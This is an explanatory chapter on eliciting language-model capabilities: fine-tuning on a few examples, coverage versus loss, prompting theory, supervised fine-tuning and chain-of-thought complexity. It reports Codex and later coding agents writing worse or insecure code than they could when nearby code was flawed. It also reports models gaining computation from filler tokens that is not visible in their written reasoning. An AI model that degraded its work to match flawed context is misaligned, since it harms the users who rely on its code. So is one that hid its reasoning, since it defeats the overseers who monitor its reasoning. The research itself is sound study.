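Finzi and colleagues found both kinds of content in cellular automata. These are rows of cells, each 0 or 1, in which a fixed rule repeatedly updates every cell from its own value and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. With rule 15, the loss soon reached its minimum. With rule 30, it did not fall at all, and with rule 54, it kept falling slowly as the models used more computation. All three rules are equally short and equally easy to run, but rule 30 produced almost pure noise for these models, while rule 54 produced a lot of structure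 they could learn.

For rule 54, some models were also trained to write out the intermediate rows before the final one. Below a certain amount of computation, these models did worse than models that predicted the final row directly. Above that amount, they suddenly described the data much more compactly, probably because they had learned to apply the rule one update at a time. Even when a task requires written steps, a model can therefore fail to benefit from them because it has not learned to carry them out reliably.

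Models can also fail in ways that more reasoning steps do not fix. Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Fail*, describe reasoning that settles on a wrong path early, so that reading more of the reasoning makes the failure harder to detect. In such cases, a new sample may help more than a longer chain of reasoning. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models to count identical items. Half lost the exact count at 50 items or fewer, and none kept it beyond 627. In 77 pairs that differed in whether the model reasoned first, reasoning left the median counting limit unchanged. Using a different symbol or separator could change a model's limit severalfold, so failure on one form of a task is weak evidence about the task in general.

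Success with written steps is also ambiguous because the steps may help a model recall facts rather than compute an answer. The facts in Calderon and colleagues' test required no chain of inference, yet reasoning models recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the stored facts that they could not recall directly. The figure was at most 20 per cent for facts they had not stored, so the steps had mostly helped with retrieval. A tester can separate recall from computation by putting all the necessary facts into the prompt and comparing answers with and without steps. If the steps still help, recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

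### Fine-tuning on a few examples

Before training, a model may score zero on a task either because it lacks the skill or because it has the skill but seldom shows it. A little training often reveals which is true. *Bits That Count* tested tasks from arithmetic to reading comprehension and found that when a model already had the skill, a single example was in many cases enough to unlock a large part of its best performance. Teaching a new skill to a comparable level took orders of magnitude more information.

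Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, provide the measure behind this comparison. For each training example, they take the model's loss before it trains on that example and subtract the final model's average loss on new examples. The sum is the excess description length:

EDL = Σ (loss on example i before training on it − final loss on new examples)

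Suppose two models both start with a loss of 3 bits per answer and end at 0.5. One drops to 0.5 after a single example, so its EDL is 2.5 bits. The other improves steadily over 1,000 examples, so its EDL is about 1,250 bits. Their scores before and after training are identical, but the second model had to absorb 500 times as much from the data. EDL is the area under the loss curve and above the final loss, which Finzi and colleagues use as a rough estimate of epiplexity.

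Experiments that train only a small part of the model give similar evidence. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the gap between a pre-trained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters closed 95 per cent of it. That few parameters could hardly store a complex new skill, so most of the skill must already have been in the model.

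The main risk is mistaking learning the answer format for learning the task. A few examples might teach the assistant to reply with only a weekday, which would raise its score from zero to one in seven by chance. Donoway and colleagues show with simple models that learning a format produces such an early improvement, separate from learning the task. One control is to train a second copy on the same questions with the answers shuffled. The copy can learn the format but not how to find the answer, so any extra improvement in the original must come from more than learning the format.

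If accuracy barely changes, the weights probably lack the knowledge or skill. This is the least certain of the four diagnoses because poor training settings or poorly chosen examples could also explain the failure. Training on more examples can make it more certain, since slow, steady improvement over thousands of examples suggests that the model is learning something new.

### Why a lower loss can mean worse coverage

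Developers save copies of a model during training, called checkpoints, and usually pick the one with the lowest loss on text it has not seen. If they plan to draw many samples, or to train further by rewarding good ones, they also need good answers to be probable enough to turn up. This is coverage. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, measure it with what they call the coverage profile. Write p for a source of good replies, such as the training data or an expert, and q for the model. For a prompt x and a reply y drawn from p,

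Cov_N = the probability that p(y | x) / q(y | x) ≥ N

This is the share of p's replies that are at least N times less likely under the model than under p, so a lower value is better. If p always gives one correct answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.02, that answer is 50 times less likely under the model. The model therefore fails to cover the answer at any N up to 50 and covers it at any larger N. This fits the earlier result that 50 samples include the answer about 64 per cent of the time.

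If the model covers p's replies well and a scorer can recognise good replies, best-of-N sampling does nearly as well as p. Let Cov_M be the fraction of p's replies that the model fails to cover at level M. If Cov_M is at most one half, 2M ln(1/ε) samples bring the success rate to within Cov_M + ε of p's. For example, if Cov_M is 5 per cent at M = 50 and ε = 0.05, about 300 samples bring the success rate to within 10 percentage points of p's.

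Coverage is also necessary, because without it the method will fail on some task. Suppose 20 per cent of p's replies are at least 200 times rarer in the model's output, and a task accepts only those replies. A sample from p succeeds 20 per cent of the time, but a sample from the model succeeds at most 0.1 per cent of the time, so the chance that any of 100 model samples succeeds is at most 10 per cent. A real task may be easier, because it may accept other replies that the model gives more often. If only the final answer counts, the model needs to cover that answer but not any particular way of reaching it.

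KL divergence is the average of log(p/q) over p's replies, while the coverage profile measures how often that value is large. The average can improve while the worst cases get worse. For example, a model might have to choose between two rules, one right for 90 per cent of prompts and the other for 10 per cent, without being able to tell which applies.

| Probability given to common / rare rule | KL divergence (bits) | Uncovered at N = 5 | pass@1 | pass@10 |
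|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.5 | 1.000 | 0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 / 0.1 | 0.469 | 10% | 82% | 96.5% |

The second row has less than half the KL divergence of the first, and its results are better with one sample but worse with ten.

Chen and colleagues produced this effect in a small transformer that had to find paths through graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, and the training data always used one of them. One rule determined that path in 90 per cent of the graphs, and the opposite rule determined it in the other 10 per cent. The prompt determined which rule applied, but the calculation was too hard for the model to learn. The KL divergence kept falling during fine-tuning, but coverage was best partway through, when the model handled both kinds of graph. Coverage then worsened as the model got better on the common kind and worse on the rare one. For large N, coverage predicted pass@N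 better than KL divergence did, and the checkpoint with the lowest divergence was not the best one to sample from.

The task was built to bring out this conflict, so it does not show how common the conflict is in large models. Chen and colleagues also prove that training on next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and can do so even when the KL divergence remains very large. They call this more favourable result the coverage principle. Suppose one reply in a thousand is of a kind absent from the training data, and the model gives it a probability of zero. The KL divergence is then infinite, but the model still covers the other 99.9 per cent of replies. In a second graph experiment, the divergence grew in proportion to the length of the path while coverage stayed about the same. All of this assumes that the training data contain good replies to the task.

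Loss is therefore a reasonable way to narrow down checkpoints but a poor way to make the final choice. Nobody can compute the coverage profile directly for real text, because p is unknown, but checkpoints can be compared with one another. For each pair of checkpoints, Chen and colleagues count the held-out examples to which the second gives at least N times as much probability as the first. They then choose the checkpoint whose highest count against any other is lowest. In the graph task, this method picked better checkpoints for sampling than choosing the lowest KL divergence did. Where a program can check the answers, it is simpler to measure pass@k on the intended task, with k set to the number of samples the developer can draw. A developer who will draw 100 samples per question may do best with a checkpoint that has a higher loss, and even a lower pass@1, than one saved later.

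## Steering by text with prompts, examples and supervised fine-tuning

If a model can give a good answer but rarely does, the easiest fix is to change the text it continues. A prompt is evidence about who wrote the text and what they were doing, and the model adjusts its probabilities to fit. Worked examples strengthen that evidence, and supervised fine-tuning can add more of it than fits in a prompt.

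### One question in four versions

Suppose a cook wants to know whether a green potato is safe to eat. (Green potatoes can contain solanine, a toxin, so the usual advice is to cut away the green parts or throw the potato out.) The first three prompts below suit a base model, and the last suits a model tuned to follow instructions.

| Version | Text the model receives | Evidence about the author | Evidence about the task |
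|---|---|---|---|
| Bare question | "Is it safe to eat a green potato?" | Almost none | Someone has asked a question, but an answer need not follow |
| Document framing | A page titled "Food safety advice from a toxicologist", with the question as a heading and "Answer:" below it | An informed, careful writer | An answer comes next, in an unknown style |
| Worked examples | Three other food questions with short, correct answers, then the potato question | Someone who answers such questions correctly | An answer of the same length and style |
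| Instruction to a tuned model | "Tell a home cook in two sentences whether a green potato is safe to eat." | Training has already made a helpful assistant the likely author | The instruction specifies it |

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, describe how base models given a bare question tend to repeat it, add more questions, supply background or give answers people find unhelpful. Framing the question as part of a document makes such replies less likely. Lin and colleagues used a template with headings that mark where an answer should begin and end.

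Putting worked examples in the prompt is called few-shot prompting, or in-context learning. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested which parts of the examples matter. They ran two base models on MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations in which GPT-4 grades each reply from 1 to 10. These are the scores for the first turn.

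| Content of the three examples | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Questions with their correct answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |
| Answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Each answer moved to the next question | 5.04 | 5.69 |
| Answers taken from other kinds of task | 4.13 | 3.73 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the answers, which show the style and quality to expect. Mismatched answers gave worse results than no examples, since they are evidence that replies in the document don't fit the questions. With six examples instead of three, pairing each answer with the next question lowered Llama's score to 2.13.

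The base models did fairly well without examples because Zhao and colleagues used greedy decoding and a penalty on repetition. Base models were sensitive to these settings, while a tuned model scored about the same whatever the settings.

### Prompting error and pre-training error

Adding examples to a prompt should make the task clearer, but it can't make up for a poor predictor. *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates the error caused by an unclear task from the error in the predictor itself. Its theory covers examples with intermediate steps and treats plain question–answer pairs as a special case.

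In their model, a hidden task determines how each example is generated, much as the hidden regime did in Corielli's coin example. A perfect predictor does not know the task, so it averages over all the possibilities:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | question, task) · P(task | prompt), summed over all tasks

Statisticians call this Bayesian model averaging. Suppose only two tasks are possible, the odds start at 100 to 1 against the right one, and each example is four times as likely under the right task as under the wrong one. Three examples raise the weight on the right task from 1 per cent to 39 per cent, five raise it to 91 per cent, and eight to 99.8 per cent.

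Hu and colleagues prove that, with high probability over the choice of examples,

total error ≤ C · e^(−λn) + pre-training error

The total error is the KL divergence between the correct distribution of answers for the task and the model's distribution. The first term bounds the prompting error, which arises because the prompt leaves some doubt about the task. This term falls exponentially with the number of examples, n, at a rate λ that measures how easily an example distinguishes the right task from the most similar wrong task. Formally, λ is a lower bound on the squared Hellinger distance between the two tasks' distributions. The constant C grows with the number of wrong tasks and is larger when the right task was rare in pre-training.

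Cutting the first term to a hundredth takes 10 examples if λ is 0.5, but 47 if λ is 0.1. If a task was 100 times rarer in pre-training, C is 10 times as large, and offsetting that takes 5 more examples when λ is 0.5. Examples that could fit several tasks are therefore a poor use of space. For instance, three food questions whose answers all begin with "Yes" don't show whether the task is to answer correctly or to reassure the reader.

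The pre-training error is the difference between the trained model and a perfect predictor given the same prompt. Rewording the prompt may lead to text the model predicts better, but no prompt turns it into a perfect predictor. Only further training can reduce this error in general.

The proof assumes that each pre-training document looks like the prompt, with several examples of one task, and that the examples are independent once the task is fixed. The task must have appeared in pre-training, and it must differ by at least λ from every task that would give different answers. The new question must come from the same task as the examples, and the trained model's log probabilities must stay within a fixed distance of the true ones. Hu and colleagues relaxed some of these conditions in extensions and found the predicted exponential fall in small regression experiments.

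Commercial models may not fit the theory. Falck and colleagues (2024) found that models such as GPT-3.5 fail a mathematical test that every Bayesian predictor of this kind must pass. Roughly, the test requires that changing the order of the examples does not change the answer much. Hu and colleagues reply to this objection that their proof assumes pre-training data of a particular form, which commercial models may not have had. This defends the theorem but makes the exponential rate a poor basis for deciding how many examples a real prompt needs, so it is safer to measure accuracy with 3, 10 and 30 examples.

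### When the prompt contains bad code

A prompt can also contain evidence its author did not intend. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code. When the examples in a prompt contained subtle bugs, such as a loop that ran one time too many, Codex wrote worse code than it did after clean examples. The gap grew with model size, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little.

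A perfect predictor would do the same, because a file with some bugs probably has more. The OpenAI researchers called this behaviour misalignment rather than incompetence, since Codex could write better code and could probably learn to recognise when a user wanted it. They thought it unlikely that the bugs had confused the model by being unfamiliar, because public code contains many similar mistakes.

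*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) found a far larger drop, probably for a different reason, in models that had to complete partly written programs. Adding a potential bug to the existing code cut pass@1 from 41–55 per cent to 0.5–3.1 per cent, lower than when the models wrote the whole program themselves. The models often overlooked the bug, rather than imitating it, and wrote the same completion as for clean code, which no longer worked.

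Later evidence was mixed. *SoK* (2025) tested six models and found that showing them functions with security flaws raised the rate of flaws in their own code by only 1.0 to 5.5 per cent, which could be chance. *Comment Traps* (2025) found that the coding assistants GitHub Copilot and Cursor wrote more defective code when the file contained defective code that a programmer had disabled by turning it into comments. Telling the assistants to ignore the commented-out code reduced the defects by at most 22 per cent.

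The effect persists in models from 2026. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) removed a security-critical piece of code from real C and C++ projects and asked coding agents to write the missing code. Each of the 20 tasks came in two versions, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. All five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, wrote secure code less often when the similar code was insecure. The rate fell by 35 percentage points on average, and it fell most for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 91 to 42 per cent. Warning the agents not to copy bugs, or giving them a general reminder about security, still left gaps of 11 to 32 points.

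Sun and colleagues also had three of the models write web applications alongside finished ones that the task did not depend on. When the finished applications were insecure, the share of new applications that were correct and secure was only 3.4 points lower on average than when there were none. This is close to the small effect in *SoK*, so the size of the effect may depend largely on whether the model needs the existing code to do its task.

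The web tasks suggest that the models mostly copy particular patterns from nearby code rather than infer that its author was careless. If they were inferring a careless author, any kind of flaw nearby should make their code worse, but flaws of a kind that could not occur in the new application made little consistent difference. When asked why they had written the flawed code, three models answered in about three-quarters of cases that they had followed similar code elsewhere in the project.

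The same models found the flaw about 70 per cent of the time when they were asked to review their work instead. So it is worth asking for a review as a separate step, and fixing known flaws before giving an agent new work in the same project.

### Limits of prompting

A prompt has to fit in the context window, the most text a model can process at once. Zhao and colleagues could fit about 50 examples into the 32,000-token window of Mistral-7B-v0.2, and more than 200 into the 128,000 tokens of Llama-3.1-8B. But the first-turn scores stopped rising after 10 to 30 examples, before either window was full. Hu and colleagues' bound would predict this if the examples had made the task clear and only the pre-training error remained. Zhao and colleagues suggest instead that examples in a prompt teach the style of a reply but are too weak a signal to teach much more. Other researchers have found that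 long lists of examples continue to help with narrower tasks such as translation and classification.

Examples can also mislead when a request is unlike them. If a philosophical question follows arithmetic examples, the examples point to the wrong task, and adding more of them makes this worse. Hu and colleagues call the result query error. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, every example was a single question and answer, and models did worse on the second turn of a conversation as the number of examples grew. Rewriting three examples as two-turn conversations raised Llama's second-turn score from 5.31 to 6.44. The theory gives no guarantee for a task that never appeared in pre-training, however many examples the prompt contains.

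A prompt also cannot supply ability that the model lacks, however expert the author it describes. In *Interactions with other approaches*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues discuss an extreme case, the decision transformer, which is trained to predict a score and then the output that earned it. A user can therefore ask for better work by writing in a higher score. Hubinger and colleagues warn that a score far above any seen in training requires much more ability than the model has. In ordinary prompting, it is safer to ask for work at the level of good examples that the model can already match on some attempts.

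### Supervised fine-tuning as conditioning on more text

Supervised fine-tuning avoids the length limit by putting the evidence into the parameters. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts paired with replies, about 750,000 tokens in total. That is nearly six times as many as fit in Llama-3.1-8B's context window. Many developers use supervised fine-tuning as the first stage of RLHF.

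Hubinger and colleagues regard such training as a way to condition a predictor on more evidence than a prompt can hold. They expect few problems when the new text resembles pre-training text, because the model is then still learning to predict documents from the world. The comparison is inexact, though. Zhou and colleagues trained on their 1,000 examples 15 times. A Bayesian predictor would get no new evidence from the repeats, but each pass changes a network's parameters again. Zhou and colleagues also found that loss on unseen text was a poor guide to the quality of the replies, so they chose among the checkpoints by hand.

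Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about data selected by a criterion, such as a high score from human raters. No natural process produces such a collection, so it is unclear what world or author the model should infer from it. They consider training on high-scoring outputs essentially the same as reinforcement learning. Most instruction data are selected to some degree. For example, Zhou and colleagues took only highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and discarded any that were written in the first person, shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096. Nothing on the web follows quite those rules, and a model trained on such answers could learn the length limits along with the helpful tone.

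The other warning is about training on text the model wrote itself. This makes the model more likely to predict what an AI would write instead of a person. It can also lead the model to predict its own future output. Many different predictions could then turn out to be correct, because making a prediction helps bring it about. Hubinger and colleagues call these self-fulfilling prophecies. They are concerned with whether the model is still a safe predictor of human text, so a developer who only wants better answers may have less reason to worry. Even so, it makes sense to record which training examples came from a model and what rule selected the rest.

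### Whether a few examples are enough

Zhou and colleagues chose such a small dataset to test what they call the superficial alignment hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and later tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use with people. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough to tune the model.

On 300 test prompts, human judges rated LIMA's reply as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43 per cent of cases, and as good as or better than that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65 per cent. LIMA also tended to beat a model of the same size fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. In separate tests with a smaller model, more varied prompts and better answers improved the results, but adding more examples alone did not. The ratings measured general helpfulness in 2023, and a polished style may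 have influenced them a good deal.

Lin and colleagues took the hypothesis further by comparing tuned models with their base models token by token. The tuned model's token was also the base model's most probable token at 78 per cent of positions, and was among its three most probable at 92 per cent. The largest differences were in words such as "However" and "Thank", and in refusals. They then wrote a prompt, called URIAL, with three examples and a set of rules. On their own test, base models with this prompt matched or beat some tuned versions.

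The token comparison understates the importance of tuning, because the base model was given the tuned model's reply up to each position. If a base model writing on its own chose the same token as the tuned model 78 per cent of the time, independently at each position, its first ten tokens would all match only 8 per cent of the time. Many of the differences come early in the reply, where they affect everything that follows. On MT-Bench, Zhao and colleagues found that URIAL usually did worse than tuning. The base version of GPT-4 with URIAL scored 7.96 on the first turn and 5.04 on the second, while the tuned version scored 8.96 and 9.03.

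The hypothesis fits tasks with checkable answers less well. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance in mathematics, coding and other tasks kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law. They called the hypothesis an over-simplification at best. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) tested how much of the benefit of tuning could be gained by changing only a model's output layer, which turns its final numbers into token scores. This made replies safer and less toxic, but the model still did worse than a fully tuned one on mathematics and factual questions.

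Part of the disagreement is about what counts as superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) defines superficiality by the length of the shortest program that gets a given score out of a model. The program can contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the parameters, so all three can be compared in bits. On school mathematics problems, the base models tested scored between 3 and 30 per cent without help. A program of 4,358 bits, about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72 per cent. One of 151 kilobytes raised it to 78 per cent, and the longest programs did little better.

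Vergara-Browne and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis, but their other results show its limits. For SmolLM3, a smaller model, the best score they could reach from the pre-trained version was 58 per cent, with a program of about 6 gigabytes. The version that its developers had fully tuned reached 83 per cent, though its training had included problems from the same collection. Program length also leaves out the work of finding the program, so a 545-byte adaptation may still have taken a lot of work. The hypothesis therefore seems largely right about decent performance but much weaker about the best performance.

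### Choosing between a longer prompt and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues compared prompting and fine-tuning with the same examples. With Mistral-7B-v0.2, first-turn scores were almost identical up to 50 examples, after which only fine-tuning continued to improve. With Llama-3.1-8B, prompting scored higher with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 to 4,000 examples to match prompting's best score. On the second turn, fine-tuning scored higher for both models, even though every example was a single question and answer. The quality of the examples mattered for both methods.

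A prompt is therefore the better starting point for someone with a few dozen good examples and a narrow task. It is quick to edit and is the right place for private or changing facts, which a search tool can supply for each request. Fine-tuning becomes more attractive when adding examples to the prompt no longer improves accuracy, or when conversations vary too much for a few examples to represent, but it needs a larger set of good replies.

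The number of requests matters too, because a model has to process the prompt each time. Thirty examples as long as LIMA's would add 22,500 tokens to every request. After 500 requests, they would add up to 11.25 million tokens, as many as Zhou and colleagues used in all 15 passes of training. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as reading a prompt, so the examples would take as much computation as the training after about 1,500 requests. That number is higher if the provider can store the processed examples and reuse them.

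The two methods also work together. Fine-tuning sets the style and format that every reply should have, and the prompt gives the details of each request. If neither method improves accuracy and the prompt already contains the necessary facts, the model may lack the skill or need more computation before it answers.

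## Why writing out steps lets a model compute more

Suppose five cups, A to E, stand in a row. A prompt lists a thousand shuffles, such as "swap the first two cups" or "move the last cup to the front", and asks for the final order. All the necessary facts are in the prompt, so there is no sufficiency gap, and each shuffle is easy on its own. But a model that answers immediately has to compute the combined effect of all thousand shuffles in one forward pass. If it writes down the order of the cups after every shuffle, it only has to apply one shuffle at a time.

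### How a written token adds depth

Each layer of a transformer can use only the results of the layers below it. Layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed at the current position and at earlier ones, but not what layer 11 computed. A model with 32 layers therefore performs at most 32 successive rounds of computation before it answers, however long the prompt is.

Writing a token gets around this. The result at the top layer becomes a token, which enters the next pass at the bottom, where all 32 layers can use it. Writing n tokens gives the model n further passes, each building on the ones before. If the model writes five tokens after each of 100 shuffles, it makes 500 passes, or up to 16,000 successive layers of computation. Each token carries little information, at most 17.6 bits with the 201,088-token vocabulary of gpt-oss, but the order of five cups needs only about 7 bits.

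The first four shuffles might go like this.

| Shuffle | Order the model writes |
|---|---|
| (Start) | A B C D E |
| Swap the first and second cups | B A C D E |
| Move the last cup to the front | E B A C D |
| Swap the second and fifth cups | E D A C B |
| Swap the first and second cups | D E A C B |

To write a new row, the model has to find the previous row and the next shuffle, then rearrange five letters. The thousandth row is about as hard as the first, though the model has more text to search. But mistakes carry forward, so a model that gets each row right 99.9 per cent of the time has only a 37 per cent chance of getting a thousand rows right.

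If the model gives its answer before explaining it, the explanation cannot have helped, because the pass that chose the answer had already finished.

### Why one pass is probably not enough

With two cups, only the number of swaps matters, so a network can take a shortcut by counting them all at once and checking whether the total is odd or even. More complicated shortcuts exist for three and four cups, but nobody has found one for five.

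A network can save time with five cups by merging neighbouring shuffles. Any two shuffles in a row have the same effect as some single shuffle, so the network can merge the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, all at the same time. Each round of merging halves the list, so 1,024 shuffles become one after ten rounds. But each doubling of the list adds a round, so no fixed number of rounds is enough for lists of every length.

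Complexity theory makes this precise with circuits, which are networks of simple gates that each compute one bit from the bits fed into them. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. The classes in the table describe how the resources needed to solve a problem grow with the input length, n. In the two circuit classes, the number of gates can grow at most as fast as some fixed power of n.

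| Class | What it allows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | Circuits with the same depth at every input length, including gates that report whether most of their inputs are 1 | Multiplying, sorting, tracking two cups |
| NC1 | Circuits whose depth grows with the logarithm of n, with a fixed limit on the inputs to each gate | Tracking five cups |
| P | Anything an ordinary computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n | Finding the shortest route on a map |

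Each class contains the one above it. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) builds on David Barrington's 1986 theorem that tracking five or more items is NC1-complete. So if TC0 circuits could do this tracking for lists of every length, they could solve every problem in NC1. Most researchers believe that they cannot.

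### What each number of steps makes possible

Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, survey what researchers have proved about transformers that write different numbers of steps.

| Steps written for an input of length n | Problems a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to log n | Still only problems in TC0 |
| In proportion to n | Five cups, and everything else a Turing machine can do in time proportional to n |
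| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

A Turing machine is the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time.

The limit in the first row follows from the fixed number of layers. A small stack of gates can simulate each layer, so a fixed number of such stacks can simulate the whole network. The stacks include gates that detect a majority because attention averages over many positions. The proof assumes that the number of bits the model uses for each number grows with log n. If the number of bits is fixed, attention cannot spread evenly over a very long text, and the model can compute even less.

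The second row means that writing a few summary lines does not remove the limit. For a million shuffles, log₂ n is about 20, and in theory a transformer that writes 20 steps is in the same class as one that writes none. A number of steps proportional to the number of shuffles is enough for the cups, because the model can write the new order after each shuffle.

A transformer can solve every problem in P by simulating a Turing machine in the text it writes. Each token records one step of the machine, including which way the head moved. Because the transformer has no tape, it finds the symbol under the head by adding up all the moves so far, looking for the last time the head was in the same place, and reading what the machine wrote there. This proof uses a simplified form of attention that averages equally over the positions with the highest score.

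### The unproved assumption

The limits in the table are proved, but nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1. TC0 could even equal P, and Kolaitis and Sengupta listed whether it does as an open question in August 2026. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) calls proving strong limits on general TC0 circuits a central open problem. If TC0 equals NC1, some transformer with a fixed number of layers could track the cups through any list in one pass, although its layers might have to get wider as the list got longer.

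Conjectures of this kind have recently become less secure. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the conjecture that 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle, takes exponential time to solve. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains how many other results had relied on it. A month later, Anthropic and OpenAI proved that VP and VNP differ, an algebraic counterpart of the claim that P and NP differ. Aaronson's *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) discusses both results and puts his confidence that P and NP differ at 96 per cent. Whether P and NP differ was still an open question in December, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). None of this settles whether TC0 equals NC1, so the argument about the cups still rests on a conjecture.

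*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran, November 2026) proves, without relying on such a conjecture, that a transformer that already writes at least about n steps can solve more problems if it writes slightly more steps. For example, some problems are solvable with about n^1.01 steps but not with any fixed multiple of n.

The proof starts from the time hierarchy theorem of 1965, which shows that Turing machines can solve more problems when they have sufficiently more time. A transformer that writes t steps can imitate a Turing machine running for time t, and a Turing machine can imitate the transformer in time t³. If transformers could solve no more problems with t⁹ steps than with t, Turing machines could solve no more problems in time t⁹ than in time t³, which the theorem rules out.

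To narrow this gap, Le and colleagues pad the input with blank symbols, because a longer input allows more steps. If n^1.01 steps were no better than n, padding would show that n^1.02 steps were no better than n^1.01. Repeating the argument would show that even n⁹ steps were no better than n, which is impossible. The result concerns growth over ever longer inputs, so a user can't use it to predict whether 1 or 10 per cent more reasoning would help with a particular question. It guarantees that some problems need the extra steps, but these may be unlike anything a user would ask.

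### What training finds, and at what lengths

All these theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, which training may not find. Huang and colleagues proved that ordinary training on worked steps can teach a one-layer transformer to solve short versions of two tasks. In one, the model must track a single item through shuffles of five items. In the other, which is easier, six positions form a ring and every move is a rotation.

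The model trained on the ring task solved lists much longer than those it had trained on, while the model trained on the shuffling task managed only a fixed multiple of its training length. Huang and colleagues trace this difference to attention. Only one rotation moves an item from second place to fourth, but 24 of the 120 possible shuffles of five cups do so. These alternatives make it harder for the model's attention to pick out the right step.

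Further training on the model's own written steps reduced the problem. The model solves problems of one length, trains on its solutions, and can then solve problems twice as long. Seven doublings take it from 8 shuffles to 1,024. The proof covers a very simple network, so it shows that such training can work, but not how well it works for a large language model.

The theorems are also limited because they concern inputs of every length, while real inputs must fit in the context window. If a 32-layer model could merge pairs of shuffles once per layer, one pass could handle 2³², or about 4.3 billion, shuffles. If each merge took two layers, it could handle 65,536. At four tokens per shuffle, that list would fill a context window of about 256,000 tokens, the size Kolaitis and Sengupta mention as an example. So when a real model fails to track 100 shuffles in one pass, the TC0 limit is unlikely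 to be the reason. More likely, training never taught it to merge pairs, or its layers are too narrow to do so.

A reader commenting on Computational Complexity (2025) similarly notes that such theory is difficult to apply, since even "shallow" networks may have hundreds of layers. The theory is more useful for predicting which tasks are likely to benefit from written steps. These are tasks where each step depends on the previous result, such as tracking a bank balance, running a program or following a game.

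### Do the words matter, or only the extra tokens?

A written derivation gives the model intermediate results to read and more positions at which to compute. Experimenters can help separate these two benefits by replacing the reasoning with filler tokens, which are meaningless text such as a row of dots between the question and the answer. The filler is the same for every question, so it cannot carry a result from the last layer of one pass to the first layer of the next. The model can do more work in parallel at the filler positions, but the number of layers it can apply in sequence stays the same.

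In 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with dots and found no benefit. The next year, Jacob Pfau and colleagues showed that small transformers could learn to use such filler, but only with training designed for it. Later models could use filler without such training. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested Claude Opus 4.5 on 907 mathematics problems, mostly from easy school competitions.

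| What came before the answer | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 45% |
| Repeated dots | 50% |
| Counting to 300 | 51% |
| 300 words of dummy Latin text | 51% |
| The problem stated five times | 51% |
| Written reasoning, 12,000 tokens | 91% |

Filler raised the score by about 6 percentage points, while written reasoning raised it by about 45. So most of the benefit of written reasoning on these problems came from something filler could not provide. The problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and Greenblatt notes that filler may have helped only with the arithmetic.

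The effect varied between models. On generated arithmetic problems, counting to 100 did not help GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or the later GPT-4.1. It lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53 to 32 per cent, though stating the problem ten times raised the score to 68 per cent. Claude 3 Opus, from 2024, was the first model that Greenblatt found to benefit measurably from filler or repeats.

*Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found similarly mixed results among 13 models. Counting to 100 raised five models' scores on arithmetic or four-digit multiplication by at least 7 percentage points, while others gained nothing. Claude Opus 4.5's arithmetic score rose from 46 to 57 per cent. Opus 4.6's rose from 62 to 92 per cent, but the researchers could not insert the filler directly through its interface, which may have distorted the result.

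Some of the gain from filler may come from something other than extra computation about the question. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions from attending to the question or anything else before them, Qwen3-235B still improved on multiplication in one setting. They suggest that the filler may have changed how the model distributes its attention or treats positions in the text.

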